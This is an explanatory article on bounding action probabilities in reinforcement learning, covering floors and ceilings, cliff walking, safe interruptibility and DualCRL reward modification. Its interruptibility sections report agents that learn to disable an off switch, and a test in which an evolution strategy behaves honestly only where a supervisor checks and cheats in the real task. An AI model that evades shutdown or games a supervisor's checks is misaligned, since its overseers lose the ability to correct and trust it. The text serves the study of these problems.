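# Bounds on action probabilities as behavioural constraints in reinforcement learning

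## What it means to bound the probability of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. It learns a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Designers mostly steer an agent by changing the reward, but they can also restrict the policy directly by setting a minimum or maximum probability for an action in a given state. For example, a delivery robot that passes an inspection bay might have to pull in at least one time in ten, whatever the reward for doing so.

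De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, call such a restriction an action density bound, where the action density is the value π(a|s). They prefer to keep the reward simple and specify the desired behaviour as a constraint, because tuning a reward by hand to get some behaviour in one region takes a long time and can spoil behaviour in states the designer did not consider.

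### Values on a small grid

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use a five-by-five grid. Each cell is a state, and the four actions move the agent one cell north, south, east or west. Most moves earn no reward. A move that would take the agent off the grid earns −1 and leaves it where it was. In the top row, any action in cell A, in the second column, earns 10 and moves the agent to the bottom of that column, and any action in cell B, in the fourth column, earns 5 and moves the agent two cells down.

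The agent wanders this grid forever, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. Discounting solves this: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, here 0.9. The value V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under its policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The two define each other:

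$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. These are the Bellman equations. If the agent picks all four directions with equal probability, cell A has a value of 8.8. This is less than the immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands on the bottom row and tends to bump into the edge. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back up the column and collects 10 every five steps, so A has a value of 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

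For the best policy, the second equation becomes V(s) = max Q(s,a), with the maximum taken over actions. In the top-row cell between A and B, going west is worth 22.0, north (into the wall) 18.8, south 17.8 and east 17.5, so the agent always goes west. An unconstrained agent in a problem like this never needs to randomise, because some best policy gives one action probability 1 in every state.

Entropy measures how random a policy's choice of action is. In a state s it is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 when one action has probability 1 and log 4, about 1.39, when four actions are equally likely. Many training methods use entropy regularisation, which adds entropy to the reward, with a weight α called the temperature, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. This makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), so worse actions are less likely but never have zero probability.

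### Floors, ceilings and when they fit together

An action-density bound puts a floor L and a ceiling U under and over a probability:

$$L(a|s) \le \pi(a|s) \le U(a|s)$$

An action with no bound has floor 0 and ceiling 1. A policy that satisfies all the bounds in a state exists exactly when no floor is above its own ceiling, the floors add up to at most 1, and the ceilings add up to at least 1. Two floors of 0.6 can't both be met, because they add up to 1.2. Three ceilings of 0.3 can't all be met in a state with only three actions, because the probabilities would add up to at most 0.9. The conditions are sufficient because, if the number assigned to each action rises continuously from its floor to its ceiling, the total starts at or below 1 and ends at or above 1. At some point the total equals 1, and the numbers at that point form a policy.

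De Cooman and Suykens give the two sum conditions for policies. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has the same two conditions for the environment's transition probabilities. The intervals there represent what the modeller does not know about the environment, whereas the intervals on a policy represent the action probabilities the designer will accept.

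A designer can check these conditions one state at a time, because a bound in one state puts no condition on the probabilities in another. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities, use the name rectangularity for this independence. It matters for more than feasibility. Since each state has its own separate set of allowed probabilities, call it Π(s), the Bellman equation survives with one change:

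$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot|s)\,\in\,\Pi(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Under such bounds, the agent chooses the best permitted mixture of actions instead of a single best action. A rule that links two states, such as "go left equally often in these two rooms", would prevent the agent from solving each state separately.

### Filling the probabilities

Once the Q values in a state are known, the best policy within the bounds can be found without a search. Every action first receives its lower bound. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest Q value until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next best, and so on until none is left. This policy is optimal because whenever a better action is below its upper bound and a worse one is above its lower bound, moving probability from the worse to the better raises the expected value. Suilen and colleagues describe the same procedure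 with the order reversed, for an adversary who picks the worst transition probabilities an interval permits. De Cooman and Suykens solve the problem for all states together as a linear programme.

The delivery robot is at a junction with three exits: a fast road worth 10, a back road worth 6 and the inspection bay, worth 0. The designer wants it to choose the bay at least 10% of the time and the fast road at most 60% of the time.

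| Exit | Value Q | Floor | Ceiling | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Back road | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Inspection bay | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The robot must choose the bay with probability at least 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for the two roads. It takes the fast road with probability 0.6, the upper bound for that road, and the back road with the remaining 0.3. The value of the junction is then 7.8. Without bounds, the robot would always take the fast road and the value would be 10.

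Both bounds in this example are binding, meaning that the best policy meets them exactly and would change if the designer loosened them. Lowering the floor by 0.01 moves that much probability from the bay to the back road and raises the expected reward by 0.06. Raising the ceiling by 0.01 moves that much from the back road to the fast road and raises the expected reward by 0.04. The floor alone would reduce the expected reward by 1.0 and the ceiling alone by 1.6, but together they reduce it by 2.2 rather than 2.6, because with the ceiling in place the probability sent to the bay comes from the back road, where the reward is only 6.

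Entropy regularisation with a temperature of about 5.5 gives nearly the same probabilities for the three exits: 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10. If the bay turned out to be a trap worth −1000, entropy regularisation would reduce its probability to almost zero, but the floor would keep it at 0.1, making the junction worth −92.2. A floor holds however low the action's value is, which is the reason to use one and also the main way it causes problems.

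### A floor is a forced move

The floor in the example can also be viewed as an override that steers the robot into the bay on one visit in ten and leaves it free to choose on the rest. The best the robot can achieve is the same either way. It can still choose the bay on its free visits, which brings the overall probability above 0.1, as a floor permits.

Sutton and Barto prove a version of this in *Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of the textbook. They consider policies that give each of the |A| actions in a state a probability of at least ε/|A|, for some small ε, so that the agent keeps trying every action. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.025, so none can exceed 0.925. Sutton and Barto then build this requirement into a new environment. The agent may use any policy there, but with probability ε the environment ignores the chosen action and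 picks one at random. The best value in the new environment equals the best value in the old one with the minimum probabilities.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, drop the requirement that the forced action be uniformly random. The override can follow any fixed policy, and its probability can differ from state to state. That covers every set of floors. Write m(s) for the sum of the floors in state s. With probability m(s) the environment draws the action in proportion to the floors, and otherwise the agent chooses. When there are no ceilings, the constrained Bellman equation becomes

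$$V(s) = \sum_a L(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \bigl(1-m(s)\bigr)\max_a Q(s,a)$$

A ceiling also carries over once it is rescaled. At the junction the robot can freely allocate 0.9 of the probability, so an overall ceiling of 0.6 becomes a ceiling of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, on its free choices. Those choices are worth 8.67 on average, and 0.9 times 8.67 gives the same 7.8.

This equivalence is useful mostly because forced moves are easier to reason about. Someone planning a walk along a ledge could reasonably ask what happens if a gust pushes them sideways one step in twenty. A 5% floor on the probability of stepping sideways creates the same problem, and an agent that plans well under the floor will plan as it would for the gust.

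### Effects in the bounded state and before it

A bound has a direct effect on the actions the agent takes in the bounded state, which the filling rule gives. It also has an upstream effect on choices in earlier states, even if those states have no bound. If a bound lowers the value of state s by Δ, the value of an earlier action that leads to s with probability P falls by γPΔ, and the agent switches to another action if that action was close enough in value.

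The textbook grid shows how much this depends on where the bound sits. With a floor of 0.2 on going east in the top-row cell between A and B, the agent goes west from that cell only 80% of the time, and the cell's value falls from 22.0 to 21.1. From the cell just below, going north then west to A used to be as good as going west then north, but now only the second route is best. No other cell loses any value, since each has an equally good route that avoids the bounded cell. An agent that starts anywhere else and follows the best policy never enters the bounded cell, so it never makes the eastward moves the designer asked for.

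If we replace that floor with one of 0.2 on going south in the cell directly below A, the agent still walks through that cell. The cell is on the loop the agent follows to collect its 10 points, and the shortest detour adds two steps, which would reduce its return more than the occasional slip does. The value of cell A drops from 24.4 to 22.9, and the value of every other cell on the grid falls too. In the cells on either side of the bounded cell, the agent used to be indifferent between passing through it and going along the top row. It now goes along the top row.

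Shani and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss. For each state, they multiply the probability of a forced step by the loss from taking that step once and then following the best unconstrained policy. The limit is the largest of these products divided by 1 − γ. For the floor below A, one forced step south loses 4.18, so the limit is 0.2 × 4.18 / 0.1, or about 8.4. The largest actual loss is 2.3, in the bounded cell. The limit is loose here because it allows for a forced step at every moment, whereas the agent usually passes the bounded cell once a lap. The single-step loss is probably more useful, since a designer can use it to judge which states are suitable for a floor. It is small where the agent can recover in a move or two and large where one wrong step does lasting damage.

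Bounding action probabilities cannot raise the best achievable reward, because every policy that satisfies the bounds was already available without them. This holds in every state and for any floors and ceilings, as long as the policies are compared on the same reward. But designers usually add a bound because the reward leaves something out, so the constrained policy may well be better by their own standards.

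The argument is also about the best policy, which training does not always find. Shani and colleagues show that if an agent's value estimates are off by up to δ, acting on them can lower its expected return by up to 2(1 − m)γδ/(1 − γ), where m is the probability of a forced move. The agent's own mistakes matter less when something else chooses the action more often, but this is useful only if the forced moves are reasonably good.

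### Limits on the size of an action, bans and visit quotas

Engineers also use the phrase "action bounds" for something else: a limit on how large an action may be. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work with actions that are continuous numbers, such as a target speed, and give each state an interval from a_L(s) to a_U(s) that the action must stay in. Their method has two steps. The agent first produces a normalised action ã between −1 and 1, from a probability distribution cut off at those ends. A rescaling function then stretches that range onto the permitted interval. The simplest one is linear:

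$$a = a_L(s) + \frac{a_U(s)-a_L(s)}{2}\,(\tilde a + 1)$$

Actions outside the interval have zero probability density, both during and after training. Inside the interval, the agent may choose any action with any frequency. An action-density bound would constrain how often the car chooses each permitted speed.

De Cooman and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane highway, where a virtual driver chose a desired speed and a lateral position. They used knowledge of traffic to calculate a safe maximum speed and a safe lateral range for each situation. Over ten training runs per method, the constrained drivers never crashed, even at the start, and their performance levelled off after roughly 200,000 training steps. The unconstrained drivers took about 800,000 steps to level off, still crashed occasionally, and never reached the same reward. This is consistent with the argument about smaller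 sets, because the unconstrained driver could in principle have learned everything the constrained one did, but didn't in the training it got. The experiment tested hard limits on action values, so it leaves open how far the results apply to floors and ceilings on probabilities. The method also allows only one interval per state, which is awkward when a driver could pass an obstacle on the left or right but not go straight on. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, work on the truncated distributions that such methods rely on.

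Forbidding an action is a special case of bounding its probability, with a ceiling of zero. For discrete actions, designers usually do this by deleting the action from the list of choices. A low but nonzero ceiling is much weaker than a ban. If the ceiling on a dangerous action is 0.01, an agent that takes the action with that probability on each of a hundred visits to the state has a 63% chance of taking it at least once.

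Then there are limits on how often the agent visits a state. The visitation density d(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in s:

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

Multiplying the share of time the agent spends in state s by π(a|s) gives the share of time it spends in s taking action a. A designer can also limit these shares, but the effect differs from that of limiting π(a|s). A floor of 0.2 on the probability of going east applies only when the agent is in the cell, so an agent that stays away satisfies it automatically, as happened on the grid. A floor on the visitation density of going east in that cell would require the agent to go there.

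De Cooman and Suykens point out that checking sums is no longer enough for limits of this kind, because the environment may make them impossible to meet. On the grid, suppose the agent starts in the top right corner and the designer wants it in the bottom right corner, four steps away, for at least 70% of the discounted time. Even if the agent goes straight there and stays by bumping into the wall forever, it spends only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the discounted time there. A floor on an action's probability can't fail in this way, since the agent controls its own choices in a state no matter how it got there.

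### Groups of actions and continuous actions

A floor can also cover a group of actions. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for updating a trained policy with safety guarantees, includes the condition that the n safe actions in a state have a total probability above n/(n + 1). With three safe actions, the total must exceed 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25, so the most probable action must be safe. The drawback is that the condition tightens as n grows, and with 19 safe actions the total must exceed 0.95.

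Viewed as a forced move, a group floor is milder than a floor on one action, because the agent must take an action from the group but can choose the best one.

When actions are continuous, some grouping of this kind becomes unavoidable. Under a policy that spreads its probability smoothly over steering angles, the chance of steering exactly 3 degrees is zero, just as the chance that a person is exactly 1.8 metres tall is zero. So a floor of 0.1 on that angle is out of reach for every smooth policy. π(a|s) is now a probability density, which gives a probability only after integration over a range of actions, and a floor on the density at one point doesn't help either. The policy can meet it with a spike at 3 degrees so narrow that the car practically never steers there. What a designer can require is that the agent steer within some region R of angles, say between 2 and 4 degrees, at least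 a share ℓ of the time:

$$\int_R \pi(a|s)\,da \ge \ell$$

The agent can then put that share wherever in R it does best. A floor on the density across the whole region is stricter. If the density must be at least 0.05 per degree everywhere between 2 and 4 degrees, the agent has to steer in that range at least 10% of the time and spread those moves over the whole range.

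## Small forced chances that change the route: cliff walking and interruption

The best-known example of an upstream effect is a grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which they use to compare two learning methods. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except a move onto the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

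The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, in 13 moves. A route along the middle row takes 15 moves, and one along the top row takes 17. An agent that never made a stray move would walk along the edge.

During training the agent sometimes makes stray moves because it chooses actions by a rule called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action it currently rates highest, and with probability ε it picks one of the four directions at random. Every action in every square therefore has a minimum probability, or floor, of ε/4, which is 2.5% at Sutton and Barto's setting of ε = 0.1. The floors are meant for exploration, but on the squares next to the cliff they have the same effect as a deliberate floor on the probability of stepping off.

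### How two learners value the edge

Both methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates Q(s,a) and correct one entry after each move. Suppose the agent takes action a in square s, receives reward r and arrives in square s'. Each method then shifts Q(s,a) a small part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

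In Q-learning's target, a' is the action with the highest estimate in the new square, while in Sarsa's target it is the action the agent takes there, even if that is a stray move.

An edge square halfway along the cliff is six moves from the goal, so carrying on from it is worth −6. Stepping off gives a reward of −100 and leaves the agent 13 moves from the goal, so it is worth −113. Q-learning always uses the −6 in its target, however often the agent falls from that square. Sarsa usually uses the −6 too, but on one visit in forty the next action is a step off the cliff and the target contains −113 instead. On average, this lowers Sarsa's estimate of the square's value by about 2.7 points.

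The loss then spreads backwards. The previous edge square leads to this one and has its own 2.5% risk, so the loss there is roughly twice as large. Once the corrections reach the first of the ten squares, the loss there is about 27 points. Climbing to a higher row loses 2 or 4 points, so Sarsa learns to climb.

Over many visits, Sarsa's average target weights the value of each next action by the probability of taking it. Its estimates therefore approach the solution of the constrained Bellman equation, in which every action has a probability of at least ε/4. Q-learning's estimates approach the solution without these floors. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it is running, and Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of one policy while running another.

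Sutton and Barto plot the total reward per episode over 500 episodes. After an initial period, Sarsa collects around −25 per episode and Q-learning around −50. Q-learning does worse in training even though it has learned the values of the best route, because that route runs along the cliff edge and the agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa takes a longer path through the upper part of the grid. If ε shrank gradually to zero, both would end up on the edge path.

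Q-learning's route is better if the stray moves stop after training, because Sarsa's detour then wastes a few moves. The detour is worth taking if the stray moves continue, for example because of a worn motor or a permanent floor on action probabilities.

### How small a floor is enough

At ε = 0.1, an agent on the edge path avoids falling on each of the ten squares with probability 0.975. Ignoring other random moves, it gets past all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so about 22% of crossings end in a fall. An agent on the middle row falls only if it slips downward twice in a row.

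| Route | Moves | Chance of a fall while crossing | Expected return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 13 | 22% | about −50 |
| Middle row | 15 | 0.6% | about −21 |
| Top row | 17 | 0.02% | about −22 |

The returns in the last column account for all random moves and for repeated attempts after a fall. They are lower than the move counts suggest, partly because the start is next to the cliff, so every route begins with a 2.5% risk of falling.

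A rough calculation gives the value of ε above which a detour is better than the edge path. A fall from the edge loses about 107 points on average, 100 for the fall and 7 for lost progress. With ten risky squares, the expected loss on the edge path is about 10 × (ε/4) × 107, or 267ε. The top row takes 4 extra moves, so it is better than the edge once ε exceeds 4/267, or about 0.015. The middle row takes only 2 extra moves, so it is better than the edge once ε exceeds about 0.0075. When ε is 0.0075, the minimum probability of each direction is less than 0.2%.

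The middle row is the best route for a wide range of ε, including the textbook's 0.1. The top row becomes better at some ε between 0.15 and 0.2, where two slips in a row are common enough to justify two extra moves.

A floor can change the whole route even if it is too small to notice in the square where it applies. The agent then seldom visits the edge, so the floor rarely forces it off the cliff. The same reasoning applies to much larger floors, such as one of 50% on stepping towards the cliff. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding entropy to the reward can also make an off-policy learner retreat from the edge.

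### Forced actions that the agent should not avoid

Avoiding the forced action is sensible on the cliff, but it is a problem when the forced action is a person pressing a stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort, although the owner cares more about the boxes outside.

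They propose to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in its environment. A function I(s) gives the chance that an interruption is called for in state s, a separate policy π_INT gives the actions to take during one, and a number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent then acts according to

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{INT}}(a|s) + \bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a|s)$$

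This is the same as the forced move in the previous section. The first term sets a minimum probability for each action, and the agent's policy π determines how the remaining probability is distributed.

By their definition, a learner is safely interruptible if the interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. More exactly, for any I and any π_INT, there must be a way to raise θ towards 1 over time such that π becomes as good as the best uninterrupted policy, judged from the situations the interrupted agent gets into. The agent should end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

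θ has to approach 1 gradually because an agent that is always stopped at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond it. One schedule that works sets ε to c/√n and θ to 1 − c'/√n, where n counts the visits to a state and c and c' are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 1, after 10,000 visits the agent explores 1% of the time and escapes a called-for interruption 1% of the time, so both happen together on one visit in 10,000. In general that chance is 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

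Under the usual conditions for convergence, Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state, it can earn another 1, but an interruption there forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the best plan is to earn 1 at every step, which has a value of 2. If θ is at least 0.5, that plan is worth less than 1.75, while staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Sarsa's estimates include the interruptions, so it learns to stay in the first state, where it is never interrupted.

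Sarsa needs only a small change. When computing the target, the learner draws the next action from its own policy π instead of using the action the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

They also prove a weaker version of the property, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment. They leave open whether methods that search over policies directly can have the property. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning at once.

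The definition is narrower than the word "safe" might suggest, because it does not require the agent's task to be harmless. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted also does not prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this is wrong for a robot that is shut down every night at 2am, which should first put down whatever it is carrying. They suspect that scheduled interruptions need a different solution.

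### An off switch and a flask of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this. The agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there until the episode ends, at up to 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the walk longer. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but an interrupted episode scores about −100 and a completed one about 40, so pressing the button raises the average score by roughly 70 points, minus a few for the extra steps.

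Two agents each trained for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. On the interruption tile, the agent might choose to go left while the override makes it go up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the action as "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that tile often leaves it in the same place, and its estimates would have included the interruption as part of the environment. Building a forced move into the environment leaves the best achievable value unchanged, as Sutton and Barto's proof for ε-floors shows, but it changes what Q-learning learns.

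In a second grid from the same suite, the designers want the opposite behaviour. A flask of whisky on the way to some gold gives the agent 5 points but raises its ε to 0.9 for the rest of the episode, so that it moves in each direction with a probability of at least 22.5%. The gold is worth 50 points, but an agent that has drunk the whisky takes a long time to reach it, so the agent should foresee the forced actions and leave the whisky alone. Rainbow drank the whisky, but when Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning target with Sarsa's, the agent walked around the flask.

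### What the target includes

Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not explain it. They distinguish the policy the agent proposes from the policy carried out in the environment, and describe two ways to adapt Sarsa to this setting. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, while Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the proposed policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Both learn about the agent's current policy, so both are on-policy in the ordinary sense, but they behave differently.

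Langlois and Everitt trained both, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, on the off-switch grid and a smaller version of the whisky grid. An evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn more reward.

| Learner | What it uses to judge the future | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest-rated next action | No | Yes |
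| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action actually executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward actually received | Yes | No |

In these results, the agent changes its earlier choices to avoid the forced action if that action enters the learner's estimates, but not otherwise. Avoidance is right for the whisky and wrong for the off switch. The evidence for Virtual Sarsa on the off switch is slightly less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, and their convergence proof supports the table's "no".

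No learner in the table behaves correctly in both grids, but a designer who knows the source of each forced action can make Q-learning do so. Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it proposed instead of the one the whisky produced, and it could still record executed actions at the off switch. The designer has to choose which action to record for each source separately, and has that choice only when the override depends on what the agent proposes in the current state and not on the rest of its policy.

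In Langlois and Everitt's third test, the override depends on the rest of the policy. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. One time in ten, the agent gets the option it didn't choose. Whenever it enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

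Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat in both settings and were caught, averaging about −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa also tried to cheat in both settings, but it chose the simulation, where no supervisor steps in, and averaged about 0.6. The evolution strategy worked honestly in simulation and cheated in reality, averaging about 2.7. Always choosing the real task and working honestly would have averaged about 1.8. Each learner learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

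Empirical Sarsa avoids the state where the override applies, which is the familiar upstream effect. The evolution strategy learned to change its policy so that the override never triggers, which a fixed floor doesn't allow. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring learners may be the best ones to have here, because their cheating is obvious to the supervisor.

### Later tests

An agent can also leave the off switch alone because its training never rewards pressing it. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learns from a person's choices between clips of its behaviour, on the assumption that the person would never favour a clip of the agent evading interruption. After 50 such choices on an off-switch grid, the agent never pressed the button in 100 trials. Unlike Q-learning's protection, this kind depends on the person's judgement.

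Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid, with no explanation of the symbols and no training on the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 on the hidden safety score, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini averaged −18 and GPT-4.1-mini −46. But the Qwen model's reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, once shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Since none of the models had learned from interruptions on this grid, we can't infer from the scores how training with interruptions would affect them. The Qwen result does show that leaving the button alone is weak evidence that an agent is indifferent to interruption.

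For agents with memory, an interruption can also cause problems after it ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that a pilot or safety system sometimes steers briefly. The drone's policy keeps a running memory of its observations, which continues to update during an override. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision was higher.

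Their training method leaves overridden steps out of the policy update, so it doesn't reinforce or discourage commands the drone didn't issue, but it keeps those steps in the value estimates. By the reasoning above, this could affect the drone's earlier choices if the overrides happened in particular places. In training they came at random times, so the drone couldn't have avoided them by changing its route.

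Conrad and colleagues reduced the damage by giving the policy a signal when its last command had been replaced and by processing that signal separately from the ordinary observations. Their best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard policy with memory, trained with the same interruptions, and it flew just as well when nobody intervened.

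## Learning reward changes that enforce the bounds

An ε-greedy agent always meets its floors because random moves are built into how it acts. DualCRL, a method by De Cooman and Suykens, instead leaves the agent free to choose and changes its reward. The method learns a bonus for each action the agent takes too rarely and a penalty for each action it takes too often, and adjusts them until the best policy under the changed reward also satisfies the bounds.

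The name refers to duality, a result in optimisation theory that pairs a problem with another that has the same optimum. A constraint in one problem becomes an extra variable in the other, and here these variables are the bonuses and penalties.

### A linear programme over visits

De Cooman and Suykens treat the visitation densities as the unknowns, both d(s) for each state and p(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s) for each state and action. They look for the shares of time with the highest average reward:

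$$\max_{d,\,p}\ \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(s,a) = d(s), \qquad d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\iota(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s',a')\,P(s|s',a'), \qquad p(s,a)\ge 0$$

Here ι(s) is the probability that the agent starts in s. The first condition requires the shares for the actions in a state to add up to the share for that state. The second holds because an agent can be in s only if it started there or has just moved there. Any shares that satisfy all the conditions belong to some policy, and dividing p(s,a) by d(s) gives that policy's action probabilities.

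Since the unknowns appear only in sums with fixed weights, this is a linear programme. Its partner has the state values as unknowns:

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_s (1-\gamma)\,\iota(s)\,v(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The solution is the lowest values that no action can exceed, which are the values under the best policy. Both programmes have the same optimum, so a designer can add a constraint to the first and see how the second changes.

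A bound on π(a|s) limits the ratio of p(s,a) to d(s), and a ratio is not linear. Multiplying through by d(s) solves this:

$$d(s)\,L(a|s) \;\le\; p(s,a) \;\le\; d(s)\,U(a|s)$$

The programme stays linear, and a standard solver can solve it if the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known. DualCRL is meant for the usual case, where the transition probabilities are unknown.

### How a bound turns into a bonus

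The Lagrangian of a constrained problem is its objective plus one extra term for each constraint. Each term is the constraint's slack, meaning the amount by which the policy more than meets it, multiplied by a non-negative number called a multiplier. Let r_L(s,a) be the multiplier for the floor on action a in state s, and r_U(s,a) the one for the ceiling. The bounds then add

$$\sum_{s,a} r_L(s,a)\,\bigl[p(s,a) - d(s)L(a|s)\bigr] + \sum_{s,a} r_U(s,a)\,\bigl[d(s)U(a|s) - p(s,a)\bigr]$$

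to the average reward. Some of these terms contain d(s), which is the sum of p(s,a) over all the actions in the state, so they apply to each of those actions equally. Collecting everything that multiplies p(s,a) gives the reward modification:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + r_L(s,a) - r_U(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{b} r_L(s,b)\,L(b|s) \;+\; \sum_{b} r_U(s,b)\,U(b|s)$$

The multiplier for a floor is a bonus for the action, and the multiplier for a ceiling is a penalty. The two sums at the end are the same for every action in the state, so they do not affect which action is best there. They do change the state's value, which can affect whether an agent chooses to go there.

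At the optimum, each multiplier times its slack is zero, a condition called complementary slackness. If the policy takes an action more often than its floor requires, the slack is positive, so the bonus must be zero. De Cooman and Suykens use this to show that only binding bounds alter the reward. They also prove that the solution of the bounded linear programme gives the best policy within the bounds, and that this policy takes only actions with the highest value under the modified reward.

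Complementary slackness also explains the two sums. Averaged over a policy's choices in a state, the whole modification comes to

$$\sum_a r_L(s,a)\,\bigl[\pi(a|s)-L(a|s)\bigr] + \sum_a r_U(s,a)\,\bigl[U(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\bigr]$$

At the optimum, every term is zero, so the bonuses, penalties and offsets cancel out on average and the adjusted value of the state equals its true value.

### A fork with two routes

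A robot reaches a fork on the way to its charging dock. Going direct is worth −5, and a detour past a checkpoint is worth −9. The designer wants the robot to take the detour at least half the time. Under this bound, the fork's value is at most −7, the average of −5 and −9.

A bonus of 4 makes the two routes equally attractive, since −9 + 4 = −5. But with the bonus alone, the fork would appear to be worth −5, the same as without the floor, and the robot would have no reason to avoid it. The offset is the bonus times the floor, 4 × 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from both routes gives −7 for each.

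DualCRL has to learn the bonus of 4. The next table shows the fork with other bonuses, each with its matching offset.

| Bonus | Direct | Detour | Value of the fork to a robot that takes the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −9 | −5 |
| 2 | −6 | −8 | −6 |
| 4 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 6 | −8 | −6 | −6 |

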